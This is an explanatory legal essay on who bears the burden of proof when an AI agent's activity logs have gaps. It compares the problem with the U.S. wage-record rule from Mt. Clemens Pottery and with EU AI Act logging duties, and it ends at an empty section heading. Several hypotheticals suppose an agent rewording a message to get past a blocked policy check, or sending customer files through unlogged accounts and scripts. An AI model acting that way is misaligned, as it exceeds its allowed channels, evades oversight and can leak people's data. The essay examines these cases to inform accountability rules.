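# Who bears the burden of proof when an AI agent's activity logs are incomplete

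## What agent logs record and what a burden of proof decides

An AI agent is a software system that acts on someone's behalf with little human direction, for example by sending emails, changing files or making payments. Most of what people can later learn about these actions comes from the agent's activity log, a file that software writes while the agent works. These logs often have gaps. When an agent causes harm and its log doesn't establish what it did, a court or regulator must still decide the dispute, and the rules on the burden of proof determine which side loses on the points that remain unresolved.

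American employment law has dealt with a similar problem since 1946. Employers must record their workers' hours, and if an employer keeps poor records, a worker who sues for unpaid wages may prove the hours with a fair estimate. Applying this rule to AI agents would be an argument by analogy, and judging it requires some knowledge of how an agent's log is created and what a burden of proof does.

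### How an agent acts and who writes the log

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction on how to do so. A language model that can plan and book a holiday has a good deal more agency than an image classifier, which has very little.

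The language model inside such an agent only produces text. To do anything it needs a harness, the software that runs the agent, calls tools for it and usually writes its log. (Chan and colleagues use an older word, scaffolding, for much the same thing.) The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, say to email a document to a customer. The harness carries out the request and passes the result back, the model asks for the next step, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Along the way the harness adds entries to the log. For an agent that handles customer correspondence, an entry might look like this:

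```
2026-11-12 14:03:22 | run 4471 | step 9
tool: send_email | to: j.ortiz@example.com | attachment: statement_oct.pdf
result: sent
```

At the ninth step of this run, the agent emailed a statement and the mail tool reported success. The log entry has no field for the text of the email or for whether a person approved it.

The operator is the organisation that puts the agent to work. The EU AI Act, which will require automatic logging for high-risk systems, uses the term "deployer". The provider supplies the AI system that the operator uses. The claimant is the person or authority who says that the agent caused harm or broke a rule. These parties see different parts of what happened. An injured customer may have seen only the injury. As Chan and colleagues point out, the deployer generally has access to everything the agent outputs, while the company behind a single tool, such as a flight-booking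 site, sees only what concerns its own service.

In practice, only the software running an agent writes its log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, audited sixteen agent frameworks, the ready-made software on which companies run agents, for any record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that produced it. They found none. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log written by the running software. The audit used language models to do the reading, so individual verdicts could be wrong, but a second vendor's model also found no framework that passed.

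### What a log leaves out

Some gaps come from ordinary engineering. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a tutorial on agent evidence for lawyers and security staff, lists choices that engineers make long before any dispute. A log entry may record a tool call's details or only that the call happened. The system may keep its logs for 30 days or for 400, and it may log every request or one in a hundred. The tutorial concludes that somebody designed the log and that the design determines which questions it can answer. This is more modest than the claim it tests, that a log is the first draft of its operator's defence. The conclusion seems right, and it matters when choosing a legal rule because many operators with poor logs will never have meant to hide anything.

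A log can also list every action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits what the agent asked for and what came back, so an auditor cannot reconstruct what happened. The paper also shows that a single missing field can make a whole class of questions unanswerable. If a rule requires prior approval for every outside email but the log format has no field for approvals, the only possible answer to whether the agent complied is "undecidable", however many entries the log contains.

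Missing context causes a similar problem. In another of their examples, the log shows an agent reading customer records and then sending an email. It omits that a policy check blocked the agent's first attempt, and that the agent reworded the message and got a person's approval on the second. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell whether the email passed the check the first time or the agent got around the policy by retrying.

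The hardest gaps involve off-channel actions, which are agent actions that don't go through the channel its log records. Suppose the log covers the company's mail tool, but the agent also has the password to a messaging account. A script the agent started earlier sends a customer's file from that account. The log may show that a script started, but it will have no entry for the message.

The other common example is a tool call that the harness drops. Dai and colleagues found this in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, which accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Replies went missing in this way, or for one other reason, on 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The dropped calls never ran, so they did no direct harm, but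 a dispute about what the agent tried to do would lack the best evidence. Of the 365 unaltered records that the researchers compared with a separate account of the runs, 33 would have misled a reader, though they looked as orderly as the rest. Nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

Many agent actions are recorded only in the agent's own log, but sometimes an outside system has a record too. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a scenario in which a firm's agent emails documents and a separate system, the mail gateway, logs the delivery. One authenticated email that broke the firm's policy refutes a claim that the agent complied, even if other records are missing. If there is no such email and required records are missing, the claim remains undecidable.

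### Who loses when the evidence is even

An auditor can write "undecidable" and go home. A judge has to rule for somebody.

Suppose a mortgage broker's agent opens a customer's income statement at 14:02, and by evening a rival lender has a copy. The log shows the agent opening the file and finishing its task at 14:09, with nothing in between. The agent could have sent the file through a messaging account that the log does not cover, but the customer's accountant also had a copy and could have passed it on. No other evidence points either way, so whoever has the burden of proof loses, whether that is the customer, who would have to prove that the agent sent the file, or the broker, who would have to prove that it did not.

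The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) that "burden of proof" covers two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to bring forward enough evidence on a point for it to be considered. A customer with only a suspicion would not meet it, but this customer probably does, because the log records that the file was opened on the day of the leak. The burden of persuasion, which decides the broker's case, is the risk of losing on a point if the evidence leaves the decision-maker undecided.

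In *Schaffer*, the same judge ruled differently once the burden of persuasion moved. Parents in Maryland wanted their school district to pay for their son's private schooling, arguing that the district's plan for his disabilities was inadequate. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the district carried the burden. The administrative judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", or evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, because American law normally leaves it with whoever asks for relief.

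The Court added that very few cases end in a true tie. That may be true of school hearings, where teachers and experts can testify. Ties should be more common in disputes over an agent's seven unlogged minutes, because no one may have witnessed them.

The parents' best argument was that the district knew more than they did. Courts sometimes relieve a party of proving facts that only its opponent knows. But the Court found that this rule has many exceptions, and that Congress had already addressed the imbalance by giving parents access to school records and a right to an independent evaluation. This reasoning applies only partly to agents, because a court can order the broker to hand over its log but cannot obtain entries that the harness never wrote.

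A U.S. agency would probably need legislation to make operators lose disputes over agent logs when the evidence is evenly balanced. For years the Department of Labor applied a "true doubt" rule to certain benefits claims, under which the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) because the Administrative Procedure Act places the burden of proof on the party seeking an order unless another statute provides otherwise.

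### How strong the proof must be

The standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be, whoever bears the burden of supplying it. In American civil cases the standard is usually preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. A 51 percent probability is enough. An even chance falls short, which is why the outcome of the broker's case depends on who bears the burden.

A party's control over the evidence does not by itself raise the standard of proof it must meet. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), sales representatives claimed overtime, and their employer had to prove that they fell under an exemption. The workers argued for a stricter standard than preponderance of the evidence, partly because employers control much of the evidence in wage cases. The Court unanimously refused, noting that employers also control much of the evidence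 in discrimination cases, where the ordinary standard applies. Courts apply a stricter standard when a statute or the Constitution requires it, and in a few unusual cases such as the removal of citizenship. A claimant facing a poor agent log will therefore gain more by arguing that the other side must prove a fact than by arguing for a stricter standard of proof.

### Inferences and presumptions

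A decision-maker usually has to reason from a missing entry to a verdict, and the law distinguishes the steps it may take from those it must take. California's *Evidence Code section 600* defines an inference as a conclusion that can logically and reasonably be drawn from established facts. A presumption is a conclusion that the law requires. In the broker's case, a judge who learns that the agent had the password to the unlogged account may infer that the agent used the account, or may find the evidence too weak. If a statute made an unexplained gap count as proof of sending, the judge would have to draw that conclusion unless the broker answered.

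Most presumptions of this sort are rebuttable, which means the decision-maker must draw the conclusion from a proved fact unless the other side disproves it. How much the other side must do varies widely. Under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a presumption ordinarily shifts only the burden of production. The broker would have to bring some evidence that its agent did not send the file, perhaps server data showing no outgoing traffic, but the customer would still carry the burden of persuasion. California's *Evidence Code section 604* treats one category of presumption in much the same way. Once there is evidence that could support the opposite finding, the judge decides the point as if the presumption had never existed, though ordinary inferences remain open. A stronger kind of presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, so the broker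 loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Anyone drafting a rule on missing log entries has to specify which kind of presumption they mean.

### Three ways to treat the gap

The law could leave the risk with the customer, as the American default does. But operators would then gain from keeping thin logs, because a missing entry cannot be used against them. The law could instead put the risk on the operator from the outset, so that the broker pays unless it proves what its agent did not do. Operators would log far more carefully, but they would also pay for some leaks that an accountant caused. Decisions that place the whole burden of persuasion on the defending side from the start are also extremely rare, according to *Schaffer*.

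The remaining possibility is to start with the burden on the claimant and shift it once the claimant has shown certain facts. The wage rule that the Supreme Court created in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* works this way. An employer's inaccurate or inadequate records allow a worker to rely on a "just and reasonable inference", as the Fifth Circuit summarised the rule in *United States Department of Labor v. Five Star Automatic Fire Protection, L.L.C.* (2021). For agents, the difficulty is choosing which facts the claimant must show. If pointing to a gap were enough, almost any log would shift the burden and the rule would in effect impose strict liability, but a claimant who had to prove what the missing entry contained would still carry the original burden.

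No court or legislature appears to have applied the wage rule to an AI agent as of early December 2026. Courts have only begun to deal with agents' records. According to ComplexDiscovery, no order had squarely tested whether an agent's log is authentic as of late August 2026. *New Frontiers in Spoliation* (2026), a legal commentary from Subject to Inquiry, noted that courts did not seem to have settled what counts as reasonable steps to preserve AI records. On 2 December, a Kansas judge ruled that a man had violated a court's confidentiality order by giving an AI agent access to protected files. According to Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission under a protective order*, the man conceded that the agent had reviewed one of the documents, so there was no gap in the evidence on that point.

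Lawmakers have come closer, though on related questions. The European Union's product liability directive covers software and, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), presumes that a product is defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence. But a company that hands over a sparse log in full has arguably disclosed what it had. Rhode Island's bill *H 8052* (2026) would create a rebuttable presumption for AI-caused injuries, but it concerns mental state. The U.S. Justice Department told prosecutors on 3 December to consider whether a company's records permit a reliable account of what its AI did. That guidance creates no new legal obligations, as Robinson (2026) reports in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, so it doesn't change who bears the burden.

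*Acting with AI* (2026), a scholarly proposal for American tort law, goes further and urges courts to respond to incomplete or strategically sparse agent logs with familiar tools. These include adverse inferences (conclusions drawn against the party responsible for the gap) and shifting the burden of proof. The paper argues that the company most likely to face liability has a conflict of interest because it also controls the main evidence.

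## The wage-and-hour rule on missing time records

In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), the Supreme Court case behind the wage rule, the employer had time clocks and its workers punched them every day. The cards didn't show the disputed work, and an agent's log often has the same defect.

The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 guarantees a minimum wage and overtime pay, now one and a half times the regular rate for hours beyond 40 a week. Section 11(c) of the Act, in Title 29 of the U.S. Code, requires employers to "make, keep, and preserve" records of wages and hours. Workers can sue for unpaid wages and usually recover an additional equal amount as liquidated damages.

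### The pottery and its time clocks

The Mt. Clemens Pottery Company employed about 1,200 people at a quarter-mile-long plant in Michigan, and paid nearly all of them piece rates. The company allowed 14 minutes before each shift for workers to enter at one corner of the building, punch a clock, walk to their benches and get ready. About 200 people shared each clock and about 25 could punch it in a minute, so the last person in the queue clocked in at least eight minutes after the first. Workers then walked between 130 and 890 feet to their benches and did small jobs such as putting on an apron, greasing their arms, switching on machines and sharpening tools.

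The company counted paid time from the next quarter hour after a worker punched in to the last quarter hour before the worker punched out. If someone punched in at 6:46, out for lunch at 12:14, in again at 12:46 and out at 4:14, the company credited 8 hours of the 8 hours and 56 minutes that person was punched in.

Seven workers and their union sued for overtime on behalf of the workforce. They said everyone worked about 56 minutes a day more than the company credited, and that all the time between punching in and punching out was working time anyway.

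The trial court sent the case to a special master, someone a court appoints to hear evidence and report findings. He recommended dismissal. He found that production did not regularly begin before the scheduled time, and that late starts and early finishes offset the few early starts. Walking to the bench was not paid work by industry custom. The workers had not shown that those who arrived early had to be there, and they had no reliable evidence of how long the work with aprons and tools took.

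The district judge accepted most of this. But he did not believe that people on piece rates would stand ready at their benches for five to seven minutes without starting, so he devised a formula. It subtracted seven minutes from the time between punching in and the morning shift, and five minutes in the afternoon, to allow for clocking in and walking. The rest counted as work. He awarded the workers $2,415.74. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed the judgment. It considered the formula guesswork and held that workers had to prove the extent of their overtime with something better than an estimated average.

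### What the Supreme Court decided

In June 1946 the Supreme Court held, with two justices dissenting, that the master and the appeals court had required too much proof from the workers. If a worker lost whenever he could not prove the exact amount of unpaid work, an employer would benefit both from keeping bad records and from the labour it had not paid for.

Under the Court's rule, the worker still has the initial burden of proving that he did work for which the employer did not properly pay him. If the employer kept accurate records, the worker can use them to prove the amount of work. If the records are inaccurate or inadequate and he has no convincing substitute, he may show the amount "as a matter of just and reasonable inference".

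The employer can then respond with evidence of the precise amount of work, or with evidence that shows the worker's estimate is unreasonable. If it offers neither, the court may award damages even though the figure is only approximate.

The rule applies even without bad faith. An employer that honestly believed an activity wasn't work, and so never recorded it, still has to pay on the most accurate basis available. Applied to AI agents, the rule would cover operators whose logs are incomplete only because of ordinary engineering choices.

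The Court rejected much of the workers' claim on the facts, including the claim for waiting time. It accepted the master's finding that production began and ended on schedule. It also refused to count all the time between punches, because the clocks did not show when workers had to be on the premises or at their benches. Counting all of it would have given the first person in the queue eight minutes' more pay than the last, just for being in front.

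The workers won on the walking and the small jobs. The Court held that walking from the clock to the bench was work because the layout of the plant made it necessary, though the company owed only for the shortest route at an ordinary pace. Nobody disputed that the workers did the small jobs with aprons and tools, and the master had refused to award anything for them only because the workers could not say reliably how long they took. The new rule changed that outcome by requiring the trial court to draw whatever reasonable inferences the workers' evidence allowed, unless the company could supply accurate estimates.

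The time cards did not separately record either the preparation or any early production. The workers had proved that they did the preparation, so they could estimate the minutes. They had not proved that they regularly started production early, and the poor records did not make up for that. The mortgage broker's customer has the same difficulty. The customer would need the seven unlogged minutes to prove that the agent sent the file, and the rule in *Mt. Clemens* does not extend to that.

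### Four premises behind the rule

The rule rests on four premises: the employer had a legal duty to keep records, the employer had better access to the facts, the worker had proved a violation, and only the amount owed remained uncertain. Any argument for extending the rule to AI agents has to address each premise.

Section 11(c) required the employer to keep records. Because of that duty, the Court thought it fair to put the risk of imprecision on the employer, which could not complain about a lack of exactness that proper records would have supplied. The same reasoning would apply to an agent's operator only if it had a comparable duty from another source, such as a statute or a contract.

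The Court said that employers are in a position to know and produce the best evidence about the work. Workers seldom keep records, and the records they do keep are often unreliable. Justice Burton, in dissent, thought that the pottery workers themselves knew best what small jobs they did before a shift and how long those jobs took. He had a point, since a worker knows when she puts on her apron. The majority's argument is stronger if it concerns who can keep a systematic record.

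The imbalance is greater with agents, because the customer did not take part in the agent's work and probably saw none of it. This strengthens the case for helping the customer, but the wage rule depends on claimants like the pottery workers, who could testify about the missing minutes from memory. The broker's customer can't testify about the missing seven minutes at all, and may have nothing from which to build a fair estimate.

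Courts ordinarily refuse to award speculative damages, and the company could have objected that an estimate was speculative. The Supreme Court answered that this rule applies only when the fact of damage is uncertain. It was assuming that the workers had already proved unpaid work, so only the amount of damage was uncertain.

Some agent disputes would fit this pattern. Suppose a mail gateway's records show that the broker's agent sent customer files to an outside address on several days in October, but the gateway's records for the rest of the month have expired. The agent's own log has no entries for any of these messages. The customers can prove that files were wrongfully sent, but not how many. An estimate would serve much the same purpose there as in a wage case. In the dispute over the seven minutes, however, the violation itself is uncertain.

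The two situations also differ in what the defendant gained. The pottery had received the work, so even under a generous estimate it was paying for something of value. A broker whose agent leaks a file gains nothing from the leak. If a court wrongly infers that the agent leaked the file, the broker pays for harm that someone else caused.

Burton also thought it unfair to penalise an employer for not recording these minutes, because recording them would be futile. The time at issue might not average even five to ten minutes a day per person, he wrote, and small firms would find it highly impractical to track. This objection is weaker for a harness, which already handles every tool call and can usually log it with little overhead, but stronger for off-channel actions, which the harness may be unable to detect.

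### The limit for small amounts

The Court allowed one exception, the de minimis doctrine, which lets judges disregard a few seconds or minutes of work beyond scheduled hours. The Court sent the case back to the trial court to measure the walking and preparation time with this limit in mind.

The amounts of time in dispute turned out to be very small. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (E.D. Mich. 1947), Judge Picard heard new testimony himself because the master was no longer available. Both sides had changed their stories since the original hearings. At those hearings, the company had stressed how long workers took to get ready, because it needed to explain why they clocked in so early if they weren't working. One of its witnesses had said that walking 400 feet took six minutes, which is less than one mile per hour. The workers had wanted to show that they started production early,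 so they had insisted that they could walk to the farthest bench and do all their preparation within two minutes.

Once the Supreme Court had ruled that workers must be paid for walking and preparation time, each side had reason to argue the opposite of what it had argued before. Company witnesses now gave walking speeds of up to 330 feet a minute. One worker said she covered 46 feet a minute, about half a mile per hour. Another described boxes strewn along her entire 500-foot route, which Picard thought would have made it as hazardous as any obstacle race.

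Picard relied instead on distances that both sides had agreed on and his own judgment of a fair walking pace. He calculated that the walk from the clock took about one to three minutes. Preparation took most workers less than three minutes a day. In one department where the men had to change clothes, walking and preparation together took 9.72 minutes. He held that all of this time was de minimis, so the workers recovered nothing.

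Picard added that he still believed the workers had been telling the truth about starting production before the scheduled time, but he had to follow the master's 1943 finding that they had not started early. The workers withdrew their appeal in April 1947, and the Sixth Circuit dismissed it for good in *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co* (1947). The case had given American workers a useful rule of proof, but it ended without an award.

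Some later courts have made the de minimis limit harder for employers to use. In the Third Circuit's *Secretary, United States Department of Labor v. East Penn Manufacturing Company, Inc* (2024), a battery maker paid its workers for a fixed number of minutes to change and shower but did not record how long they took. The court held that an employer must prove that unpaid time was trivial. Three other federal appeals courts had already placed that burden on employers. One reason was that employers control the information.

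The Third Circuit also considered the total unpaid time. An expert for the government estimated that workers averaged 15.6 minutes to dress before a shift and 11 minutes to undress and shower after it. The jury found that the company owed about $22.25 million to 11,780 workers, or roughly $1,900 each, which the court did not consider trivial. The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in November 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *East Penn Mfg. Co., Inc. v. Chavez-DeRemer*, 2025), though the petition raised other questions.

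The de minimis limit would work badly for agent logs if judges measured a gap by its length. Unpaid wages grow with the time worked, so a few minutes are worth little. But an agent can send a file in under a second, and the damage depends on what the file contains and who receives it. A sensible limit for agent logs would disregard missing actions that could have done little harm, however long the gap.

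### What Congress changed and what it left alone

In the six months after the decision, unions and employees filed more than 1,500 lawsuits seeking nearly $6 billion, according to the Supreme Court's *Integrity Staffing Solutions, Inc. v. Busk* (2014). Congress was concerned that judges had created huge, unexpected liabilities for employers' past conduct, so it declared an emergency and passed the Portal-to-Portal Act in May 1947.

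For work done before the Act passed, employers were liable only if a contract or an established custom made the activity payable. For later work, under section 254 of Title 29 of the U.S. Code, employers do not have to pay for walking or travelling to and from the place where a worker does the main job, or for activities "preliminary" or "postliminary" to that job, unless a contract or custom makes that time payable.

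Congress thus rejected the holding that the walk to the bench was paid work. The Supreme Court explained in *IBP, Inc. v. Alvarez* (2005) that Congress did not otherwise change the Court's descriptions of work and the workweek. In that case, employees at a meat plant had to put on special protective gear in a locker room. The Court held that they had to be paid for the walk to the production floor afterwards, because putting on the gear had already started the working day.

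The exclusions in section 254 do not address how workers prove their hours, and employers must still record those hours. Courts therefore still use the *Mt. Clemens* rule of proof for time that counts as work. The Fifth Circuit notes that the statute superseded the decision "on other grounds".

The backlash came from the wider definition of work, but it also shows the risk of applying new rules to past conduct. *Mt. Clemens* made new activities payable and made their amount easier to prove in the same decision, and it applied to years of past work. A government representative had checked and approved the pottery's timekeeping in 1939. Judge Picard said that even if he was wrong about the small amounts, it would be unfair to hold the company liable for the past. An operator could make a similar complaint if a court announced a new duty to log certain actions and then held a missing entry from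 last year against the operator. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by setting the duty in advance.

### Five Star and the test of adequate records

Five Star Automatic Fire Protection, the company in the 2021 Fifth Circuit case, installs fire sprinklers in El Paso, Texas. Its 53 construction workers filled in their own timesheets by hand, recording their total hours at each location but not their start and finish times or the order of their visits.

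The paid day ran from 7:00 to 3:30. Six former workers testified that their supervisor required them to report to the company's shop by 6:45. They loaded trucks before 7:00, left the job site at 3:30, and then had to return the trucks to the shop. The supervisor had said or implied that they should not record the extra time. The company's manual required workers to record all their hours, but the court gave more weight to actual practice.

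An investigator from the Department of Labor turned this testimony into an estimate. She added 15 minutes a day for every worker and another 30 for foremen, who usually drove the truck back. She chose low figures, even though some workers had said the drive took up to an hour. If a timesheet showed that someone had spent the whole day at the shop or at the company president's ranch, she added nothing. If it showed the shop and a job site on the same day, she added the usual minutes, because she could not tell where the worker had started or finished. She also left out four weeks a year for holidays.

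Over a five-day week, these additions come to an hour and a quarter for a helper and three and three-quarter hours for a foreman. The investigator counted back pay only for weeks when the worker's total exceeded 40 hours. The trial court awarded $121,687.37, an average of about $2,300 per worker, and an equal amount in liquidated damages.

Five Star objected that 47 of the 53 workers had never testified. But the six who did had seen their colleagues doing similar unpaid work, and the company cited no authority that six were too few. The Fifth Circuit accepted their testimony as representative evidence under the Supreme Court's later decision in *Tyson Foods*, where the test is whether the sample could have supported a verdict in each worker's own case.

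The company also argued, reasonably, that the averages ignored night shifts, out-of-town work and days at the shop. Witnesses estimated that anywhere from 2.5 to 30 percent of their own work was at night, and the company said that night crews did not have the same loading and driving. In support, it offered a summary chart that the president had made from memory. The trial court found the chart unreliable because the timesheets did not contain enough information to reconstruct the schedules, and the appeals court agreed.

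Five Star's poor records allowed the workers to use an estimate and left the company without good evidence to correct it. An operator could end up in the same position. If its agent has been sending files through an unlogged account, an engineer's recollection of how the agent normally behaves will be weak evidence, like the president's chart. Network records from the days in dispute would be much better evidence.

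Five Star also argued that its records must be adequate because nobody had explained what adequate records would look like, and operators are likely to repeat this argument. The Fifth Circuit replied that adequacy depends on the evidence available to establish liability and damages, not on whether the employer met a particular recordkeeping standard. The timesheets were inadequate because workers could not use them to show the overtime they had worked.

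Under this test, the adequacy of an agent's log would depend on the point in dispute. The database log that Nian and colleagues describe, which lists queries without their contents, could be adequate in a dispute about how often the agent used the database but inadequate in one about whose data it read. A certificate that the log meets an industry format would not settle whether it is adequate.

Without a limit, the test becomes circular. A claimant could call any log inadequate because it failed to prove the claim, even a complete log of an agent that did nothing wrong. The workers in *Five Star* avoided this problem because they had testimony that unrecorded work took place, rather than inferring it from missing entries.

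The Fifth Circuit states the rule more broadly than the Supreme Court did in 1946. It lets a worker use a just and reasonable inference to show that she did unpaid work and how much. The Supreme Court required proof of the unpaid work and relaxed only the proof of its extent. The difference hardly mattered for the six witnesses, who described their own mornings. For the other 47, the court inferred both the fact of unpaid work and its length.

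A claimant might cite this wording to argue that a court can infer an agent's missing action in the same way. The facts of the case offer limited support for this argument because the court had witnesses who saw the work and evidence of a supervisor's practice that applied across the crews. A customer complaining of one leak will often have no witnesses and no evidence of a wider pattern. The argument would be stronger if the customer could show that the same agent, under the same settings, had leaked the files of several other customers.

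### A time clock that lost its entries

In *Secretary United States Department of Labor v. Comprehensive Healthcare Management Services LLC*, decided on 3 June 2026, the Third Circuit considered a case about time records that software had failed to keep. The company ran 15 nursing and care homes in Pennsylvania. Its time-clock system recorded some punches wrongly and missed others, even when employees used it correctly. A government specialist testified that hundreds of thousands of punches were missing. The system also automatically deducted pay for meal breaks, although employees often worked through them.

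The Department of Labor sued on behalf of nearly 6,000 employees, and the trial court awarded about $35.8 million. The appeals court upheld the trial court's findings on the records and the unpaid work. It reversed the award on a separate point, holding that the Act offers no remedy for unpaid ordinary hours in weeks when an employee also worked overtime. It also sent back the question of whether certain managers were exempt from overtime pay, so the total will have to change.

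On meal breaks, the company objected that only a few witnesses had spoken for thousands of employees. Fourteen employees had testified that they regularly worked through lunch without pay, and their accounts matched even though they had worked in different homes and different periods. A regional consultant who oversaw several homes confirmed the practice. The Third Circuit found this evidence sufficient and repeated that no fixed percentage makes a sample representative. It also upheld the finding for a home where the company said there was no evidence of unpaid meal breaks, because the consultant had overseen that home too.

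The trial judge did not conclude that every employee missed every break, and the government's calculation allowed for employees who took theirs. The case is a useful example of drawing an inference from bad records without assuming the worst about every missing entry. Similarly, if an agent ran 6,000 times and part of its log was missing, proof that it often skipped an approval step would not establish that it skipped the step on every run.

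The Third Circuit also considered which claims the *Mt. Clemens* rule had affected. The trial judge had said in general terms that the rule applied because of the recordkeeping violations. The company objected that two of the claims did not involve missing records. One was that it paid employees for their scheduled hours instead of the hours they worked, and the other was that it used the wrong base rate to calculate overtime. The court agreed with the government that the damages for these claims came from the company's own time and pay records, so the burden shift had played no part in them and the judge's general remark was a harmless error.

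The court did not treat every claim as a *Mt. Clemens* claim, even though hundreds of thousands of punches were missing. A judge who applied this approach to an AI agent's logs would consider each allegation separately. If the log had a full record of payments but no reliable record of outgoing emails, the missing email records would not by themselves make it easier to prove that the agent had overpaid a supplier.

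The court said in a footnote that applying the rule to the two disputed claims might not have been wrong, because the poor records may have hidden the extent of those violations. The government had not made that argument, so the court did not decide it. The same argument could apply to an AI agent if its payments log looked complete but the agent could also use a payment account that the log did not cover.

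## Establishing who had the duty to record

The employers in the wage cases could not dispute who had to record working time, because section 11(c) put that duty entirely on them. A claimant who relies on a gap in an agent's log first has to find a comparable duty that applied to the defendant on the day of the harm and covered the kind of record that is missing. Without one, the argument from the wage rule fails and the claimant keeps the ordinary burden of proof.

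The general duty to preserve evidence is too narrow to establish who had to record an agent's activity. American courts can sanction a party that loses electronic records after it should have expected a lawsuit, but the duty doesn't cover entries that the agent's harness never wrote.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duty

The EU AI Act comes closest to section 11(c), although it splits among several companies the duties that wage law places on one employer. Article 12, as worded on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, and the provider must build this in. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs its system generates when it controls them, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reprints part of the Act.

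Article 26(6) gives operators a similar duty, also limited to logs under their control. They must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

High-risk status depends on what the agent is for. The Act's Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I lists regulated products such as medical devices and toys. An agent that only emails statements for a mortgage broker would probably fall outside both lists, but one that assesses whether customers can repay a loan would probably count as high-risk.

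Article 26(6) requires operators to keep logs that the system has generated, so an operator doesn't breach it when an entry never existed. Other parts of Article 26 may help the claimant in that case, because they require operators to follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system in line with them. An operator that switched off logging against those instructions would have broken the Act even though it had no log to keep.

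Six months is short for a legal dispute. American employers must keep payroll records for three years, which is also the longest period for which workers can normally claim back pay under the federal wage statute, so a worker who sues in time can expect the records to exist. A European operator could delete an agent's log in the seventh month and face a claim in the ninth without having broken any rule. The claimant's best reply is that six months is only a minimum and that a log of lending decisions must be kept longer to serve its purpose. Data protection law may shorten the retention period, while financial institutions may have to keep logs longer because they must store them with the documents that financial services law already requires them to keep.

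Operators may also struggle to prove that they kept the records they should have. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't show that those policies cover the relevant AI systems, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Duties that do not apply yet

None of these logging duties applies in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The legislators said technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

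A claimant harmed today therefore can't rely on Article 12 as a binding duty. A court might treat it as evidence of what careful companies do, but the legislature deliberately postponed the duty, which makes it a weak reason to hold a missing entry against anyone. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, points out that the delay is awkward because the Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions has applied since August 2026, while the logs that could support an explanation are not yet compulsory.

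Many agents will remain outside the rules even after the new dates. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before then, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design is unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. Companies often change an agent's model, instructions and tools, so claimants and providers will probably argue about which updates count as significant. The claimant should find out when the agent first went on sale and what has changed since.

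The European Union also removed machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. The provisions it must carry over include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so the operator of a warehouse robot may have no equivalent duty to keep the robot's logs.

### What the log had to contain

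Article 12 prescribes minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical traits. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. If any of these is missing, the claimant can point to the breach directly.

The Act requires every other high-risk system to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the operator's monitoring. It states these purposes but, according to aai-institute's compliance guide *Record keeping*, gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

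A claimant who calls a log inadequate must therefore argue from these purposes. Suppose a hiring agent's log shows that the agent sent an email but not who received it, and an applicant's medical certificate has reached a stranger. The provider could say that it logged every tool call and that the Act left the details to its judgment. The applicant could answer that privacy is a fundamental right, that threats to fundamental rights count as risks under the Act, and that nobody can identify this risk without knowing where the email went. The applicant has the better argument, because sending email is part of the agent's job and the recipient determines whether a message is routine or a leak.

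The provider's position is stronger when experts disagree about what a useful record would contain. Mahale simulated a four-step agent in which only two steps could affect the outcome: a step that retrieved information and a later tool call that usually acted on it. One method of assigning responsibility identifies the step at which the outcome became inevitable, and another identifies the step whose action made the difference. The two methods gave different answers in 52 of 60 runs, and both answers were defensible. Applying the second method properly also requires a record of the random draws behind the agent's choices, and it is hard to say that Article 12 clearly requires a provider to keep one.

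A log could thus comply with Article 12 and still be inadequate under the test in *Five Star*, which depends on the evidence needed in the particular dispute. Wage courts rarely have to separate compliance from adequacy, because federal rules require employers to record the hours worked each day, and those hours are what a worker later needs to prove. If the law did not require the missing field in an agent's log, the defendant can fairly respond to the reasoning in *Mt. Clemens* that proper records would not have supplied the fact either. A claimant who wants to use the wage rule should have to show both that the log fails to resolve the dispute and that the duty to record covered the missing information.

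### Standards that may fill in the details

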